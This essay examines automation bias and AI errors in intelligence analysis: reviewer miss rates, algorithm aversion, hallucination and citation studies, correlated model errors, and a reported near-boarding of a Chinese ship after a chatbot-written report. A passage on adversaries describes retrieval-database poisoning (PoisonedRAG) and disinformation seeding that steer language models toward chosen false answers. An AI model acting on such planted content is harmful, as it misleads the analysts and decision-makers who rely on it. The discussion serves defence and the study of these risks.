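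Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 statements and misses errors at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found for pictures. If half the statements are wrong, the reviewer misses 7% of the 5,000 errors, or 350. If 1% are wrong, the reviewer misses 30% of the 100 errors, or 30. The reviewer misses a much larger share of the errors when they are rare, but more than 90% fewer reach the next reader.

Smaller improvements in a tool are easier to cancel out if reviewers start missing more errors. If a new version halves the error rate from 2% to 1%, but the share of errors that reviewers miss doubles from 20% to 40%, then 40 errors per 10,000 outputs get through with either version. If reviewers missed more than 40% of errors, more would get through with the new version than with the old one.

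Checking a good tool's output less closely can also be reasonable. If one statement in 1,000 is wrong and each takes ten minutes to check, a reviewer has to spend about 167 hours to find one error. That much checking is worth doing for a list of buildings to bomb but not for a reading list, and an agency that wants reviewers to check every statement has to give them the time.

### What do alarms do to people?

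Many tools give advice only by flagging an item or leaving it unflagged. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when there is an alert, from reliance, the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is none, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. An analyst who opens every flagged document is complying, and one who never looks at the unflagged documents is relying.

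In principle, compliance should depend on precision, the share of flags that are real, and reliance should depend on negative predictive value, the share of unflagged items that are harmless. In the first example of 1,000 documents, precision was 32% and negative predictive value was 946 in 950, or 99.6%. A sensible analyst would treat each flag as a lead that is probably a false alarm, and the absence of a flag as good evidence that a document is harmless.

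The second figure makes the tool look better than it is, though. Since only 2% of the documents concerned a shipment, a tool that flagged nothing would have a negative predictive value of 98%. The useful comparison is the drop in the chance that a document concerns a shipment, from 2% for any document to 0.4% for one the tool didn't flag.

When the agency loosened the threshold in that example, precision fell to about 13% and negative predictive value rose to 99.9%. Analysts should then have complied less and relied more. But in experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), a tool's false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while its misses reduced only reliance. Analysts who have read too many useless flags may therefore respond slowly to the next one and also start searching unflagged documents by hand, even though the tool now misses less.

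Two tools with the same reliability figure can affect their users differently if they make different kinds of errors. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) compared two such diagnostic aids in a drone simulator. Both were 60% reliable, but one was prone to false alerts and the other to misses.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from 20 studies of diagnostic aids and found a break-even point at about 70% reliability. Below that, people did worse on average with an aid than without one. The estimate was uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction, and a poor aid did more harm when people were busy.

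*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold closer to 75% and adds that people may keep relying on an aid that falls below it, even when they would do better to ignore it. This could be because busy people find a poor answer more convenient than searching the raw data.

Agencies can't apply the 70% figure directly to a filter for rare events, because overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well such a filter works. A better measure is *d′*, which shows how well a tool distinguishes real cases from harmless ones, separately from how readily it flags cases.

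*d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)*

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The 75% threshold corresponds to a *d′* of 1.35. The document tool, with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of about 3.5%, has a *d′* of about 2.7, which is well above the threshold even though two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

### How people abandon a better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people react to seeing a statistical model make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people at a university laboratory played admissions officers. They forecast how real business students had ranked among their classmates, using details such as test scores and work experience.

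Before the main task, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. Others saw the model's forecasts and errors, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own next ten forecasts or the model's. The model was the better choice, since it was off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants, and would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38.

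People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, even though human forecasters made almost twice as much error as the model. The pattern also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own forecasts can't fully explain it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it.

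In the larger airline study, people with no experience of the model expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got about two. If an agency introduces a language model as nearly infallible, its analysts may give it up the first time it invents a quotation.

Aversion could also lead analysts to favour the legacy pipeline just because its errors are harder to see. Participants saw every error the model made, but a keyword filter's misses mostly go unseen, as they did for the lawyers in Blair and Maron's test. A language model that put one false sentence into a summary might well make a worse impression than the filter, even if it found far more of the relevant documents.

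*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), however, found that people often gave more weight to numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the results of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose control group also had more confidence in the model than in themselves. People may trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust once they see it fail. Logg and colleagues also cite research in which, on matters of taste, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's.

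People can give too little weight to an aid even when it is steady and has a good record. McCarley (2020) gave people a detection task and an automated aid that had a *d′* of 3 and estimated how certain each of its judgements was. If real and empty cases are equally common, such an aid is right about 93% of the time. A person with a *d′* of 2 would be right about 84% of the time, and an ideal combination of the two, if their judgements were independent, would have a *d′* of √(2² + 3²), or 3.6, and be right about 96% of the time. (The figures for the person and the combination are illustrations, not McCarley's results.) The participants fell far short of the ideal, using the aid about as inefficiently as the worst strategies McCarley modelled and much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's advice.

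### National-security judgements

In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 70 professionals who worked on American national security gave less weight to algorithmic advice than members of the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. They also discounted advice from people, so the problem may have been confidence in their own judgement more than a dislike of algorithms. This is some of the most relevant evidence for intelligence agencies, but the advice was a single number, which is easier to ignore than a fluent draft that an analyst has to edit.

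In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some respondents received a recommendation attributed to an AI system or to a human analyst, and could change their answer.

Respondents who knew least about AI leaned slightly towards aversion. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the aid was described as tested or highly competent.

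Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge of AI and didn't assign it at random, so their experiment can't show that knowledge caused these differences. If it did, a one-hour introduction to AI could take staff from too little trust to too much. The respondents were also members of the public, with no career or aircraft at risk. Still, the effect of a reassuring description may be relevant to Centcom, where some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence.

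### Are people and AI better together?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by an average of about a quarter of a standard deviation. That difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

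Combinations of people and AI did worst at decisions, such as judging whether an image was fake, and tended to do better at creating something. Adding the AI usually helped when people were better than it at the task, but adding people usually hurt when the AI was better. This fits the arithmetic of the four analysts, in which a person has to be very good at spotting errors for her corrections to improve an accurate tool's results.

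"Better of the two" is a demanding standard for an agency that doesn't know in advance which is better. The experiments also mainly measured how many answers were correct, but a human reviewer may be there to take responsibility or to prevent a rare catastrophe. They were all published by June 2023, so few involved a modern language model.

Later experiments with language models have found both too little trust and too much. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only the usual reference works scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it failed to use most of what it could offer. In a 2025 trial of 92 doctors by the same research group, which tested treatment decisions instead of diagnosis, GPT-4 raised scores by about 6.5 points.

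Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wrong advice on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors could consult a language model's recommendations on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, scores on those cases were more than 20 percentage points lower. The training didn't fully protect the doctors from wrong advice, and we can't tell whether it helped because the study had no untrained group.

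Trust is only one reason that people fail to benefit from an accurate model. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to almost 1,300 members of the British public. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people who consulted them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used other sources. Users often left out details that the model needed, or passed over a correct suggestion. An analyst would probably ask better questions, because she knows much more about her subject than a patient does about medicine, but a test of the model alone can't measure how well she asks them.

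*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) came closest to measuring whether trust is well placed. It compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence and with whether the answers were right. When people read the model's ordinary explanations, they overestimated the accuracy of its answers, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. This is worrying for intelligence reports, where a detailed argument is often a sign of careful work.

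An older experiment used the task most like an analyst's. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) asked management consultants to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers designed the problem so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of consultants without GPT-4 found the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. Yet the recommendations made with GPT-4 were better written and argued, even when they were wrong.

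### How far do these results apply to analysts?

Few, if any, public experiments on language models have included serving intelligence analysts. The participants in the studies above were mostly students, members of the public and doctors, and each way they differ from analysts could affect the results in either direction.

Tradecraft standards, colleagues who challenge their drafts and a reputation to protect should make analysts more careful than a student earning a few dollars. Analysts also know their subject, which may help, since experience reduced the radiologists' loss of accuracy. But the airline pilots and airport screeners were professionals too, and they made the same kinds of mistake as volunteers.

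Tools in laboratory experiments usually fail far more often than one an agency would accept. Researchers need to see enough failures in an hour or two, so they use aids that are wrong in a tenth, a third or even half of cases. An analyst may use a tool for months before she meets a serious error. The experiments on rare targets suggest that she will be less ready for it than the volunteers were, though none of those experiments ran for months. The language models tested were also several generations older than those now in use. If current models make fewer mistakes, the results on planted errors may overstate how often people go wrong, but not how readily they follow a wrong answer when they get one.

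Feedback is probably the largest difference between these experiments and analysts' work. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants the correct answer after every practice forecast, and participants became averse to the algorithm because they saw its errors. Analysts often never learn the correct answer, so they may have little chance to become averse to a bad tool or to correct excessive trust in it. The errors they notice will tend to be obvious ones, such as a misspelt name.

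Lack of feedback could also change how reviewers respond when errors are rare. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people coloured dots without telling them which answers were right. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple ones blue. Cox compares this effect with the tendency to miss rare targets, and examines how far feedback determines which one occurs. A reviewer who almost never finds an error might therefore stop looking, as the luggage experiments suggest, or start marking correct sentences as errors.

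## How do errors reach a decision unnoticed?

An unnoticed error is a wrong output that gives no sign of being wrong and passes review. To reach a decision, it has to get past everyone who handles the report, not just one tired reviewer. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report wrongly identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components of a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had supplied the identification, and the error went unnoticed until shortly before American forces were due to board the ship.

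### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the episode public on 18 September 2026 in a CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which relied on unnamed sources.

The incident began when an analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs the American military's commando forces, asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo list. The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot's answer drew on public information and secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications), and it identified material on the list as parts for nuclear weapons. According to most accounts, the chatbot combined the two kinds of information, but The Indian Express reports that the analyst gave it both. If so, the analyst chose which intercepts to use with the cargo list.

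The analyst used AI again to write up this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. The report circulated across the military, which began preparing to intercept the ship. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air.

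Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with the discovery. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, an Argentine account, adds that officials went back to the original data and found that the cargo identification didn't match it. They apparently hadn't known until then that AI had helped to produce the report.

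CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that the chatbot may or may not have been GenAI.mil. The ship's name and the exact date are still secret. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", which outsiders can't check without knowing the cargo. The same source said the report "almost started a war", but that depends on how China would have responded to a boarding.

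Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later called for inspectors general to investigate this case and the Minab strike, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Warner and Reed are the top Democrats on the Senate's intelligence and armed services committees, so they might have been able to confirm the story, but their letter cites only public reports. In Chinese state media, Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026) repeats CNN's account and adds no evidence from the Chinese side.

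Four people agree on the outline, which makes it fairly credible, but they may all have learned it from the same briefing. If so, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one person's account.

### Why do language models guess?

When a manifest doesn't show what a cargo is for, language models often answer anyway instead of saying they can't tell. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to both stages of the models' training.

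In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. It learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns that recur millions of times. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can learn it only from text that states it. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text helps estimate how many never appear. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, Kalai and colleagues predict that a model that always answers will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

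The second stage could train the model to say "I don't know", but most of the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, guessing earns an average of 0.1 points, while "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points. Kalai and colleagues found that nearly all the widely used tests they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

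OpenAI published results for two of its own models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

This explanation is convincing for questions about obscure facts, but it applies less directly to the ship, because the chatbot had documents to work from. Nobody has published the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot may have guessed at something the manifest left out or misread something it contained. A model also has to identify its doubtful answers before it can withhold them, and the Princeton group found uneven progress in that ability.

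Models invent less when they are given the source text, but they still invent some things. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, asks models to summarise documents without adding anything, then checks the summaries with its own software. On its original set of short documents, the best models added unsupported material to fewer than 1% of summaries. When Vectara introduced longer and harder documents in November 2025, the lowest rate rose to about 3%, and several leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, exceeded 10%.

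The successors to those models may do better, and Vectara's software also makes mistakes. But the jump in the error rate between the two sets of documents matters for intelligence work, where the source may be a long file of intercepts. An agency that relied on the rate for short news articles could underestimate the number of errors by a factor of ten.

### What the standard form hides

The analyst's second use of AI probably did as much to spread the error as the first. Readers can easily recognize a chatbot's answer when it appears in a chat window. But Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating the standard report as reliable.

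A report in the proper form used to require somebody to gather the sources, weigh them and write up the result, so readers could reasonably treat the form as indirect evidence that a person had done that work. A language model can produce the same headings and measured tone without any of it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI in the systems surrounding nuclear decisions could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

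Citations can also hide an error. Suppose the report on the ship cited the manifest and an intercepted call. Both documents exist and concern the ship, so a reviewer who checks only the references finds nothing wrong. To find the error, the reviewer has to read both documents and notice that neither identifies the cargo as nuclear.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check whether the citations in answers from four AI search engines supported the sentences they were attached to. About one citation in four did not, and citations fully supported only about half the sentences. Answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, possibly because a system that copies closely from its sources writes more awkwardly but strays less from what they say.

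Later tools also made sourcing errors. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that, even with web search, about 30% of the statements in GPT-4o's medical answers were unsupported by its sources. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess some 3,000 answers about the news from four popular assistants. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers.

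Specialised products do better than this, though not always by much. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research tools that retrieve real cases before answering. Depending on the product, 17% to 33% of answers got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support them. Some vendors had advertised their citations as free of hallucinations.

These studies count different things (citations, statements and whole answers), so their figures can't be compared directly. They also tested tools from 2023 to 2025 on public material. An agency's tool may search a smaller and cleaner collection, which should help, but the documents in it are often fragments of conversation, which are harder to interpret than a court judgment. Citations are still useful because they show a reviewer which documents to check.

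### How small error rates add up

A tool can be right about almost every claim and still produce a lot of faulty reports, because each report contains many claims. If each claim has the same chance *a* of being right, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in a report of *n* claims is 1 − *a*ⁿ.

*Chance of at least one error = 1 − aⁿ*

If a report makes 20 independent claims that are each 98% likely to be right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. For 95% of such reports to be free of errors, each claim would have to be about 99.7% likely to be right.

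The same formula can convert an error rate per summary into an accuracy rate per claim. If 10% of a model's summaries contain an error and each summary makes ten claims, the model gets about 99% of its claims right, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure.

In practice, errors in the same report are often related. A model that misidentifies a cargo in one paragraph will probably draw several wrong conclusions from it in the next. The average is still 0.4 errors per report (20 × 2%), but the errors are concentrated in fewer reports. With that average, the share of reports containing an error could be as low as 2%, if every claim in those reports is wrong, or as high as 40%, if no report has more than one error. The figure of one in three therefore depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent.

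A wrong tonnage in the description of a ship may change nothing, but an error is more dangerous when a conclusion depends on several claims all being right. To conclude that a ship is carrying weapons parts, an analyst may need to identify the ship, translate the manifest and work out the purpose of the goods correctly. If each step is 80% likely to be right, independently of the others, the conclusion is only about 51% likely. An honest analyst would write "probably" at each step. If a summary leaves the word out each time, the reader sees three facts and a conclusion that seems to follow from them.

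### When checks overlap

Agencies rely on several people reading each report. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second catches 80% of the errors the first missed, and 4% of all errors remain. If they always miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and 20% remain. Most pairs of reviewers fall between these extremes.

*Share of errors that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)*

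Here *m* is each reviewer's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. With a miss rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, 12% of errors get past both reviewers. An agency that assumed the misses were independent would expect 4%.

Adding reviewers helps little if they all miss the same errors. Suppose one error in ten can be found only by reading the original intercept, and no reviewer reads it. If two reviewers each catch 80% of all errors, and miss the remaining kinds independently of each other, about 11% of errors get through. With ten such reviewers, 10% still do. The officials who caught the error about the ship apparently did so because they checked the underlying data, while earlier readers may have had only the report.

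Different language models can make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with another measure, and also found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

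Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two models that both give the correct answer will seem to share a mistake if the key is wrong. But faulty keys are unlikely to explain all of it, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. The problem also predates language models. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers independently write the same program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

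Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems if they tend to make the same errors. Suppose each is right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and spread evenly across the wrong options, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong answer about 1% of the time, so an agreed answer would be about 98% likely to be right. Now suppose the correlation between their errors is 0.5, so that both are wrong on 12% of questions, and that they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. The chance that an agreed answer is wrong rises from about 2% to about 9%, and an analyst could not detect the increase from the answers alone.

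A former senior American official told CNN that the government's internal AI tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. If so, an analyst who checks an internal chatbot's answer against a commercial one could be asking nearly the same model twice.

### One error in several reports

Analysts look for corroboration, meaning support from a second source, before they rely on a surprising claim. Corroboration is powerful when the sources are independent. Analysts can calculate its effect from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a report is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.

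*Odds after the reports = odds before × likelihood ratio of each independent report*

Suppose that one suspicious ship in 100 is carrying weapons parts, and that a report of such parts is ten times as likely when a ship is carrying them as when it isn't. One report raises the probability to about 9%, two independent reports raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 91%. But the probability stays at 9% after any number of reports that only repeat the first, which intelligence officers call circular reporting.

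The 2005 report of the American commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction found that, in the case for Iraq's mobile laboratories, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had sent out almost 100 reports that all came from one defector, known as Curveball. In his speech to the United Nations, Colin Powell also cited three other human sources, including an Iraqi major. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that the major was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and the people preparing the speech failed to connect the warning with the major.

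Language models could make this kind of mistake harder to detect. A careful reader may recognise a sentence that a clerk has copied from one report into another, but a language model rewrites the sentence each time. A model that finds the claim about the ship in a database can include it in a summary of Chinese shipping, which a second tool can then use in a paper on nuclear smuggling. Each version has a new date, and the paper may cite the summary without mentioning the database. The accounts of the Chinese ship describe only one report, so there is no evidence that this happened in that case.

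Agencies can also make the same error without copying one another. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises a commentary warning that the CIA, the DIA, the State Department and the armed services will probably rely on the same underlying models. If their analysts ask the same model similar questions about the same manifest, several agencies could honestly report the same wrong identification, and an official who received all the reports would see a consensus.

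### Why the mistakes are seldom corrected

A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. The analyst who misidentified the ship's cargo found out only because the report led to an operation, which prompted a closer look. If the report had only recommended watching the ship, it might have gone into a database, and later analysts could have cited it for years.

Agencies therefore know about an unrepresentative set of errors, mainly those that nearly caused something dramatic or that somebody happened to check. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community but gave no number, and any number would leave out the undetected ones. False reassurance, such as a chatbot describing real weapons parts as farm machinery, is even less likely to be discovered because it doesn't trigger a visible response such as launching aircraft.

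Time pressure also limits feedback. Some officials told CNN that AI is putting analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster. Several of CNN's sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. That would be automation bias, but it may also be because younger analysts have the least time and standing to delay a report.

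Secrecy can keep a correction from reaching everyone who read the original, as happened with the Iraqi major. The three senators want the inspectors general to publish more of their findings about the ship, which would at least let other offices learn from them.

### When an opponent chooses the errors

The calculations so far assume that errors are accidental, but an opponent who knows that an agency uses language models can try to cause them. Suppose a tool reads 10,000 shipping documents and gets 98% of them right, and a smuggler plants false papers about his own ship. The tool's overall accuracy barely changes, but it is now wrong about the one ship that matters. Planted material could also make an innocent cargo look like weapons. Nobody has suggested that this happened with the Chinese ship.

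In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested systems in which a language model answers questions using documents retrieved from a database. When they added five specially written texts for each question to a database of millions, the model gave the answer the researchers had chosen about 90% of the time. An attacker would first have to get such texts into the database, which is easy if it includes public web pages and much harder if it holds only an agency's own intercepts. Even then, people who know their calls are being intercepted can put false information into the database by lying on the telephone.

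Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat online disinformation outside the laboratory. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, about a third of the time. The network had published millions of articles across roughly 150 sites, so one false claim could seem to have many sources. Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found in their own test that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. They argued that chatbots cited the network mainly on subjects with few better sources.

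The difference probably comes partly from the questions. NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew the network was spreading, while Alyukov and colleagues asked about a wider range of subjects. Intelligence analysts may be closer to NewsGuard's situation than ordinary users are, because they often ask about obscure ships, people and places on which little reliable information exists, and an opponent knows which of these it wants analysts to get wrong.

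### People have made the same mistake

False claims in human-written intelligence have also passed review, and one well-documented case closely resembles that of the Chinese ship. In 2001, Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Centrifuge experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and were more likely to be parts for artillery rockets.

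The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a formal paper that all the relevant agencies reviewed, adopted the CIA's view. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. The 2005 commission found that the Army's own specialists in conventional weapons had wrongly advised that the tubes were probably not meant for rockets. The wrong answer prevailed even though several expert reviewers had looked at the right evidence and had months to do so.

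People make worse identification mistakes under more time pressure. On 22 December 2024, the crew of an American cruiser mistook a US Navy jet for an anti-ship missile and fired at it, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Boarding a ship takes longer to arrange than firing a missile, and that delay may have given officials time to find the chatbot's mistake.

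The cases of the tubes and the ship don't show whether people or language models make such errors more often. The human error did far more harm. It lasted for years and helped make the case for a war, whereas officials caught the chatbot's error before anyone boarded the ship. But the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau put their objections to the centrifuge theory in the 2002 estimate, where officials could find them if they read far enough. Those who received the report on the Chinese ship seem to have had no such warning.

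## Which checks catch the errors, and what do they cost?

The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship found the chatbot's mistake by going back to the original data. An agency could require that for every report, but it takes up experienced people's time, and most reports contain no serious error. Quicker checks reduce how much people have to read or help them notice more as they read.

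### Letting the tool decline to answer

Abstention means that a tool gives no answer and refers the case to a person, usually because its confidence is below a set level. Suppose a tool answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, and the agency then has it abstain on the 20 answers with the lowest confidence. If those 20 include half the errors, 5 remain among the other 80 answers, an error rate of 6.25%. If the tool's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 20 will include only about 2 errors, and the error rate will stay at about 10%.

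Abstention reduces errors only if people do better than the tool on the cases they receive. Suppose the 20 cases include 5 of the tool's 10 errors. If those questions are hard for people too, and they get 6 wrong, abstention raises total errors from 10 to 11.

A vendor can make abstention look better than it is by choosing which error rate to report. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the share of all cases in which a tool releases a wrong answer from the share of released answers that are wrong. These are 5% and 6.25% in the example, but the gap can be much larger. If a tool answers only one question in 100 and gets it wrong, the first rate is 1% and the second is 100%.

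A language model's confidence helps predict whether its answer is correct, though often only slightly. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated as a number with a figure calculated from the probabilities of the words in their answers. On the discrimination measure described earlier, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the stated numbers scored 0.51 to 0.68 and the calculated figure scored 0.62 to 0.80. The calculated figure is therefore the better basis for deciding when a model should abstain, but not every commercial developer makes it available.

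The benefit also varies by model and language. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two models: Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Jais, built for Arabic. The table shows the error rate among the questions they answered.

| Model and language | All questions | Most confident 80% | Most confident 40% | Most confident 20% |
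|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 43.9% | 38.6% | 21.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 57.0% | 53.7% | 44.3% | 35.4% |
| Jais, English | 63.1% | 61.5% | 55.1% | 44.8% |
| Jais, Arabic | 69.2% | 68.3% | 63.4% | 54.3% |

People would have to answer four in five of the English questions themselves to get Qwen's error rate on the rest below 10%. In Arabic, more than a third of Qwen's answers were wrong even among the fifth it was most confident about. The two sets of questions were not translations of each other, so language may not explain the whole difference. Still, an agency can't assume that a confidence threshold set using English documents will work for Arabic intercepts.

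Agreement between repeated answers is another possible signal. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) combined it with several other signals to rank a model's answers to 100 questions. Of the 50 answers ranked highest, 47 were right, compared with 15 of the other 50. An office could accept the top half and have people check the rest. But the paper built and tested the ranking on the same 100 questions, so the result needs to be confirmed on new ones.

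A tool that always answers can also make its users less likely to admit that they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with questions that AI models usually get wrong, such as the colour of a team's uniform in a film. With AI advice, the share of people who answered "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. A tool ought to abstain on such questions, though its advice might well have helped on easier ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) would count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and refers the case to a person.

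### Tracing each claim to its source

A reviewer can split a report into single claims, find the source passage for each one and decide whether it supports the claim. To check "Missile parts will arrive at the port on Thursday", the reviewer would open the intercept, find only "the parts" and delete "missile".

British analysts already have to keep the records that this requires. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) tells them to keep a fully referenced version of each product, with notes on the main evidence for each judgement and any evidence against it. (PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for the profession.) Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, written by an American Air Force intelligence unit, still treats how to verify that language models' summaries follow their sources as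 a research problem.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether sources help readers judge a chatbot's answers. In its main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. They didn't know that half of the chatbot's answers were deliberately wrong. When an answer came without an explanation, adding links to sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%.

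But most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When people did click, they spent about twice as long on the question and still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 76% when they didn't. Some of that difference may exist because careful people are more likely to click.

The links led to whole web pages, so readers had to search for the relevant passage. Showing the exact sentence beside the claim should make checking faster, but it can leave out surrounding text that changes the meaning. Source checking also can't detect a lie that a report repeats faithfully, so Curveball's claims about mobile laboratories would have passed. It can't reveal what a summary leaves out either, because there is no claim to trace.

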